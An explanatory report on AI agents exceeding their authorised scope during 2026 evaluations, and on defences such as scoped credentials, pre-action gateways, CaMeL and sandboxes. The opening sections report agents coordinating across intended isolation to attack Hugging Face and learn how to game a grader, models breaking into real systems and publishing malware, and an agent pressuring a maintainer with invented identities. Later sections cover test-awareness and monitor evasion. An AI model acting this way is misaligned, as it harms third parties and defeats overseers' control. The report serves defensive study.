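In July 2026, agents attacked real organisations while they were being evaluated. The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

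Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the benchmark included some flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. The agents were trying to trick the scoring program into passing them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have cheated without the attack.

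Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks, so clearer instructions alone would not have been enough. These agents were unusual, however. OpenAI says that an internal research model was the main cause of the incident and that its models were running with reduced safeguards. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it warns were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

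The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so overreach required little skill, as with the snapshot of Opus 5 that guessed common passwords.

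Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran what it published.
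- An internal research model, the newest, stopped after concluding that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic sees this as a hint that newer models respond better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of an agent that believes a false statement in its instructions, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model continued after working out the truth.

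The third case happened at AISI, during 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

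AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to think no permitted solution existed. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

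AISI later built a simulation based on cases of this kind and tested Astra in it. In the simulation, internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly rule out internet access, this fell to 2 in 500. In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning always addressed what was in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes proceeded after getting only automated replies.

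The same model had scored zero on OpenAI's honeypots. Its restraint evidently carried over to some new situations but not others, so a developer can't infer from a zero on one set of tests that an agent will respect limits everywhere. The drop from 60 to 2 is more encouraging, because writing a clear limit takes almost no effort.

### Small rates over many runs

Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 cases, or 0.063%. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million similar tasks a day would have about 630 severe incidents daily, compared with about 1,350 with Sol. Halving the rate is an improvement, but people would still have to find and repair the damage from the remaining 630.

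During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, monitoring caught the model attempting to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to reach a service illegitimately. Anthropic says these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. The rate per job can be higher, because a completion is a single response from the model and an agent may need hundreds of them for one job. If a job takes 200 completions and each carries an independent 0.01% risk, the chance of at least one attempt is about 2% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). The true figure should be lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts probably cluster in a few difficult jobs.

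A score of zero also does not prove that an agent will never take a forbidden action. An agent that does so in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a violation (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and it would cause about 3,000 incidents over a million tasks. Ruling out much lower rates takes far more runs than most tests include.

These calculations assume that each run is independent, but the runs in the Hugging Face attack were not. One agent set up the main message board, others found it, and eventually hundreds were working towards the same goal. A developer who had multiplied a small rate by the number of agents would have expected scattered incidents instead of one large attack.

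### Agents that suspect a test

An agent might also behave well in tests because it recognises them. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Stated suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, although a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

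Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often in Apollo's own scenarios, in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because of these mentions and partly because it had only three days to test the model.

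An agent can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 published its malicious software after deciding that the real internet was a simulation. AISI says suspicion may also have made Astra behave worse in its tests. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12% overstates the danger. But an agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones could do a lot of harm, so a developer would want it to respect limits in both.

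Monitoring agents at work is an alternative to testing them, but it has a related weakness, because monitors can miss misbehaviour. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A low monitored rate, such as the one for Opus 5, includes only the misbehaviour that the monitor could recognise.

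### When the user wants the attack

Training an agent to respect its user's limits does not stop a user who asks for an attack. An intruder can name somebody else's network as the target and claim to own it. An agent that accepts the claim and stays within the task will attack only that network. The intruder might prefer such an agent, because one that enters unrelated systems is more likely to set off an alarm.

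The two Cyber models show that a developer can make an agent better at staying within its authorised scope without making it refuse to carry out attacks. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6-Cyber to carry out, for approved testers, attacks that its ordinary models refuse. It then reduced out-of-scope actions in GPT-6 Cyber, which still carries out attacks for those customers. This makes the agent less likely to exceed the terms of a tester's contract, but a thief who took over the tester's account could use the same agent.

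Training the agent to demand proof that the user owns the target would not help much, because the agent can't reliably check the proof. If the developer publishes the model's weights, its training to stay within scope may be no harder to remove than GLM-5.3's refusals were.

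## Limiting what an agent can reach

Training can't guarantee that an agent will respect its limits in an unfamiliar situation. A company can instead accept that a useful agent will notice security flaws, and arrange its systems so that noticing one does no harm. These safeguards don't depend on the agent's intentions or weaken its debugging skills.

In the sales report example, the manager's login entitled the agent to four regional files, but the server would send the northern region's file, number 4103, to any logged-in user who requested it by number. Only some of the common ways of limiting an agent would have kept it from that file.

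### Access for one job

Agents often ignore least privilege when they choose their own tools, but a company can impose it by giving them no more access than a job needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several levels at which to do this. For the sales report, the company could:

- give the agent a tool for downloading files, but none for deleting or sharing them;
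- allow downloads only while the agent is collecting figures;
- limit downloads to the four files that the manager may open;
- return only the sales columns of each file, without customers' names;
- give a helper agent that draws the charts the finished figures, but no access to the server.

The company can also limit how long access lasts. A credential is a password, key or other proof that a program may use a system. The company could issue a credential that covers only this report and expires after an hour, instead of lending the agent the manager's login. Someone who stole the credential the next day could not use it.

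*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how much narrower access reduces an agent's exposure, using tasks from an invented company with six departments. The system has 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, each worth one to three points depending on its risk. An agent with all 15 has 31 points of exposure. Limiting agents to the permissions of their user's department lowered the average to about 22 points. When a small language model also read each task and predicted which permissions the task needed, the average fell to about 5 points, 84% below the maximum.

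However, the agent lacked a permission it needed in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that the task-reading model would be ready for use only if it withheld a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met that threshold.

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however skilled it is. This is the best argument for limiting access, because it holds even if agents keep getting better at finding flaws. But it assumes the agent can't get another credential elsewhere, and that the system it contacts checks the credential properly. The file server doesn't check credentials properly, so an agent with a narrow credential would get file 4103 as easily as one with the manager's full login.

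### A check before every action

The company can add its own check so that it doesn't have to rely on the server. The agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a program outside the model, which compares the action with written rules and allows or refuses it. For the sales report, the rules would list files 4101, 4102, 4104 and 4105. The gateway would refuse a request for 4103 and return the reason, and the agent could then ask the manager to arrange access. The rules have to be this specific because a rule that simply allowed downloads from the file server would let the request through.

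*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) calls this pre-action authorisation and describes a version named the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed record of what it may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. If the record or the relevant rules are missing, the system refuses the action. A typical decision takes 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with most of the actions the system checks.

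Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Contestants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under permissive rules and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest rules. Several contestants persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate, but the separate check still blocked it.

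The zero is less impressive than it seems, because the strictest rules allowed the agent no actions and set its spending limit at $0, so no bank could use it. The contest did not measure how many attacks would succeed under rules that let the agent do its job. APort also develops and runs the system, so it has an interest in the result.

In *AIAUTHZ*, Kodathala (2026) puts the gateway on a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for, so the agent can't rewrite the rules. The gateway also verifies who sent the latest message, so text claiming to come from the owner carries no authority. Without the gateway, the models that completed the tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks in eight scenarios. With it, no attack succeeded against any of 15 models, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds longer. In a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven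 harmful actions that agents attempted, along with one legitimate payment. Eight scenarios is a small test, and Kodathala works for the company that released the gateway.

A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. When Kodathala left the agents' built-in file and web tools switched on, the model used those instead of the gateway. The agent compiling the sales report could also bypass a gateway if it could still contact the file server directly. Both systems check each action separately, so an agent could make many small payments that together exceed what its owner would have allowed.

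### The confused deputy

The file server's flaw is an example of the confused deputy problem, named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Unlike ordinary users, the compiler also had permission to write to a billing file, according to UT Austin course slides also titled *The Confused Deputy*. A user could therefore make the compiler overwrite the billing file by naming it as the place for debugging output.

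The compiler acted as a deputy for the user, but it also had its own authority. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, which it could. The file server has a similar flaw. It has permission to read every file, and when the agent requests file 4103, it uses that permission on behalf of someone who doesn't have it.

GNU's *confused deputy* page attributes the problem to separating designation from authorisation, so that a user names a thing in one way and gets permission to use it in another. Security engineers can join the two with a capability, which here means an unforgeable access token rather than an agent's skill. The token works like a car key, which both picks out a particular car and opens it.

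On a file server built this way, the manager's agent would receive four access tokens, one for each file she may open. The agent could guess that the northern file was number 4103, but it couldn't open the file with the number alone or work out a fifth token from the other four. Programmers also couldn't forget the ownership check on one route, because every route would require a token.

This is the most thorough fix for authorisation gaps, but it requires rebuilding the server. A company with hundreds of old programs is more likely to put a gateway in front of them. The program that issues the tokens can also issue too many.

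### Keeping planted instructions out of the plan

An agent can become a confused deputy too. Suppose someone writes in the western sales file that any AI reading it should email the report to an outside address. The manager's agent has permission to send email and might obey. This is called prompt injection, and it lets an attacker misuse someone else's agent.

Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to prevent it by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. On the sales report, the steps would be:

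1. A planning model reads the manager's request, but none of the files, and writes a short program that downloads the files, adds up the totals and sends her the report.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the files and extracts the totals.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

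The planted line reaches only the second model, which can't send email or change the program. It might still cause that model to report a false total. The labels and rules limit the damage, for example by preventing the program from sending email to an address that came from a file.

CaMeL would also hinder some overreach. The planning model never receives the "access denied" message, so the agent can't respond by investigating the server unless the original plan allowed for such a message. But the interpreter treats the plan as trusted, so if the original plan included requesting files by number, the company would need a separate rule to stop it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as one of CaMeL's gaps, along with manipulated outputs and indirect data leaks.

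### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents that divided up office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

Most of the improvement came from two older models. On GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Newer models may still need the protection, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model they tried.

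CaMeL's remaining failures happened when one agent read planted text and passed it to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that securing each agent separately can't generally protect a team if any of its agents reads untrusted data. They built a version that keeps instructions and data apart in messages between agents, and it stopped every attack in the test.

The protection makes agents less useful. On another set of 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The version for teams lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Stronger models seem to be better at planning before they have seen the data.

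Researchers who propose rival defences report greater drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with CaMeL, the model had to read about 2.8 times as much text and write 2.7 times as much for a typical task. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL took 105 seconds per task with one model and 165 with another, while the paper's own defence took about 32 to 41.

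CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, because the plan has to cover every pop-up and missing button in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports plans averaging 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for simpler office tasks. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could use a fake button to steer the agent down an existing branch.

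Ilia Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, co-authored both this study and the one on teams of agents. He works at AI Sequrity Company, a security vendor, but both studies report substantial drawbacks and ways around the basic design, which makes them more credible than a product demonstration.

### Treating the model as an untrusted user

An operating system is supposed to stay secure even when one of its users is tricked. Its core, the kernel, decides which files and devices each program may use. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that the software around a language model should likewise treat the model as a user who might attempt anything.

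The agent compiling the sales report could run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own folder and no view of the rest of the computer. A network filter could let it connect only to the file server, so it couldn't email the figures to an outsider or attack another company's website. A closed connection would also have kept Anthropic's test agents out of the three real organisations they entered, however skilled the models were.

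Network isolation would not protect file 4103, because the agent needs to reach the file server to do its job. A network filter controls which computers an agent can contact, but not which operations it performs on them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes the same limitation in a system for testing coding agents.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the recommended settings. The attackers messaged the agent or supplied malicious add-ons.

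| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small | 7 | 1 |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's own files, passwords and settings, all of which worked on plain OpenClaw. But every agent let one user obtain another user's data, which is an authorisation gap in the agent's own software. Every agent could also be made to send messages to strangers. Only NemoClaw blocked connections to arbitrary websites, but messages could still get out through its chat service.

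The results show that sandboxes work when they cover everything, but that current agents leave a lot uncovered. The attackers were people using the agents, so the results don't show how well a sandbox would hold against an agent that was itself trying to get out.

### The barrier is software too

The main objection to relying on architecture is that gateways, interpreters and sandboxes are all programs, and programs have flaws. An agent that can find a missing check in a file server may be able to find one in the gateway that guards it. This objection becomes more serious as agents improve. The software that runs an agent is often also supposed to restrain it, and it can have many flaws of its own. OpenClaw, for example, has had more than 100 publicly recorded vulnerabilities since November 2025, including 46 rated high or critical, according to Pirch and colleagues.

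Engineers can make a barrier harder for an agent to break through by keeping the code that enforces it small. Suppose this code has one usable flaw in every 2,000 lines, and an agent has a 20% chance of finding each flaw. A gateway of 6,000 lines would have three flaws, so the agent would have about a 49% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8³). A system of 600,000 lines would have 300 flaws, and the agent would be almost certain to find one.

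A small core does not by itself make an agent secure. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, yet seven of the attacks on it succeeded, partly because its add-ons could access each other's data. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving code out of the core helps only if that code also loses its privileges. They also recommend writing the core in a memory-safe programming language, but the programmer still has to decide who should be allowed to open a file.

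The company can also use the same model to find and repair flaws in the barrier before relying on it, which works much better if the barrier is small. Suppose that, in the invented example, it searches the barrier ten times and repairs every flaw it finds. If the searches are independent, each flaw has about an 11% chance of surviving (0.8¹⁰). The agent's chance of getting through the small gateway then falls from 49% to about 6%, but its chance of getting through the large system stays above 99%.

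Real searches are not independent, since a model tends to miss the same flaws each time. This partly helps the company, because the agent will probably also miss the flaws that the company's search missed. The advantage disappears when someone uses a stronger model or gives the agent a much larger budget. Mozilla had already searched Firefox several times and still found flaws with each new Mythos model, so a company would have to search its barriers again whenever it adopted a better agent.

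Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always does what its specification requires, instead of testing some cases. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, completed such a proof of its code in 2009. Verification can rule out whole classes of memory error, including errors that no model has found yet.

Verification offers less protection against authorisation gaps, because the specification may contain the same mistake as the program. If the file server's owners forgot to specify who may open a file by number, a verified server would still send file 4103 to the wrong person. A proof also depends on its assumptions. Uchibeke gives a mathematical argument that the Open Agent Passport refuses every action it has no rule for, but the argument assumes that the agent's software always consults it.

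Nikolaou and colleagues verify the agent's plan instead of the barrier. Their addition to CaMeL checks the plan against rules about the order of events before any tool runs. For example, a company could require the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries again. The check doesn't fix any flaws in CaMeL's interpreter.

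None of these replies makes a barrier perfect, but the objection is weakest where the company has removed access instead of guarding it. A flaw in a gateway can't give the agent a password the company never issued, or a file the company keeps on a disconnected computer.

### Permissions that are too wide or too narrow

Even a flawless barrier only enforces the rules people write, and those rules often allow too much. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who turned off their coding agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. The agents also had access to the company's live databases, and two of them deleted tables there while debugging. No harm was done, because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. Salomon,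 Shaked and Noga work for Bluebear Security, a security vendor, and don't claim that the case is typical.

People grant broad access partly because the access an agent needs changes from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the open issues in one software project, which requires only permission to read. The next task is to repair the project, which requires permission to change its code, and the one after that may involve a different project. Setting new permissions each time is tedious. Having a model set them doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites research in which leading models granted access that a task didn't need while withholding access that it did.

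Tight limits also make agents less useful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of a test computer and then under restrictions like those in many companies. The agents could contact only approved websites, couldn't change most system files and had no administrator rights. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run:

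| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21% |

Seven of the tasks were impossible because they required something the restrictions prohibited. Those seven accounted for roughly five points of each agent's loss. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

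The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from building workarounds, such as assembling a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't download it. The workarounds stayed within the rules, and such persistence makes an agent useful, but it also means that an agent will keep testing the limits of its restrictions during ordinary work. The study measured the cost of restrictions but not how much security they provided. It was paid for by Accomplish AI, which employs Davidovich and colleagues.

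A company therefore has to choose where to set its tightest limits. An agent that compiles sales reports needs a short, predictable list of files, so a strict rule barely interferes with its work. An agent that repairs unfamiliar software may need access to almost anything, so it is usually better to give it an isolated copy of the software with no live data than a long list of permissions.

### Which safeguards suit which danger

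All these limits work only if the person who runs the agent wants them. An attacker who runs his own agent can leave them out, and if he has downloaded the model's weights, he can run it without filters too. The only protection left is then the target's own defences, which use many of the same methods. If the file server's owner adds the missing ownership check, file 4103 is safe from both the manager's agent and an intruder's.

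| Danger | Capability-level safeguards | Architecture-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: an attacker uses a developer's hosted model | Refusals and filters block many requests, but can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker | The attacker usually chooses what the agent can reach, so protection depends on the target |
| Misuse: an attacker runs a downloaded model | He can remove refusals; removing the skill before release would last longer, but may harm coding | The attacker faces no limits on his own side; the target's permission checks, isolation and repairs still work |
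| Misuse: an attacker plants instructions for someone else's agent | Newer models resist most known attacks, but give no guarantee | Gateways and CaMeL limit what a deceived agent can do, at some cost in completed tasks |
| Overreach: an agent exceeds an honest request | Training lowers the rate, sometimes greatly, but results vary between situations; request filters help little | Narrow access and checks before each action work whatever the agent intends, if the rules are specific and the barrier holds |
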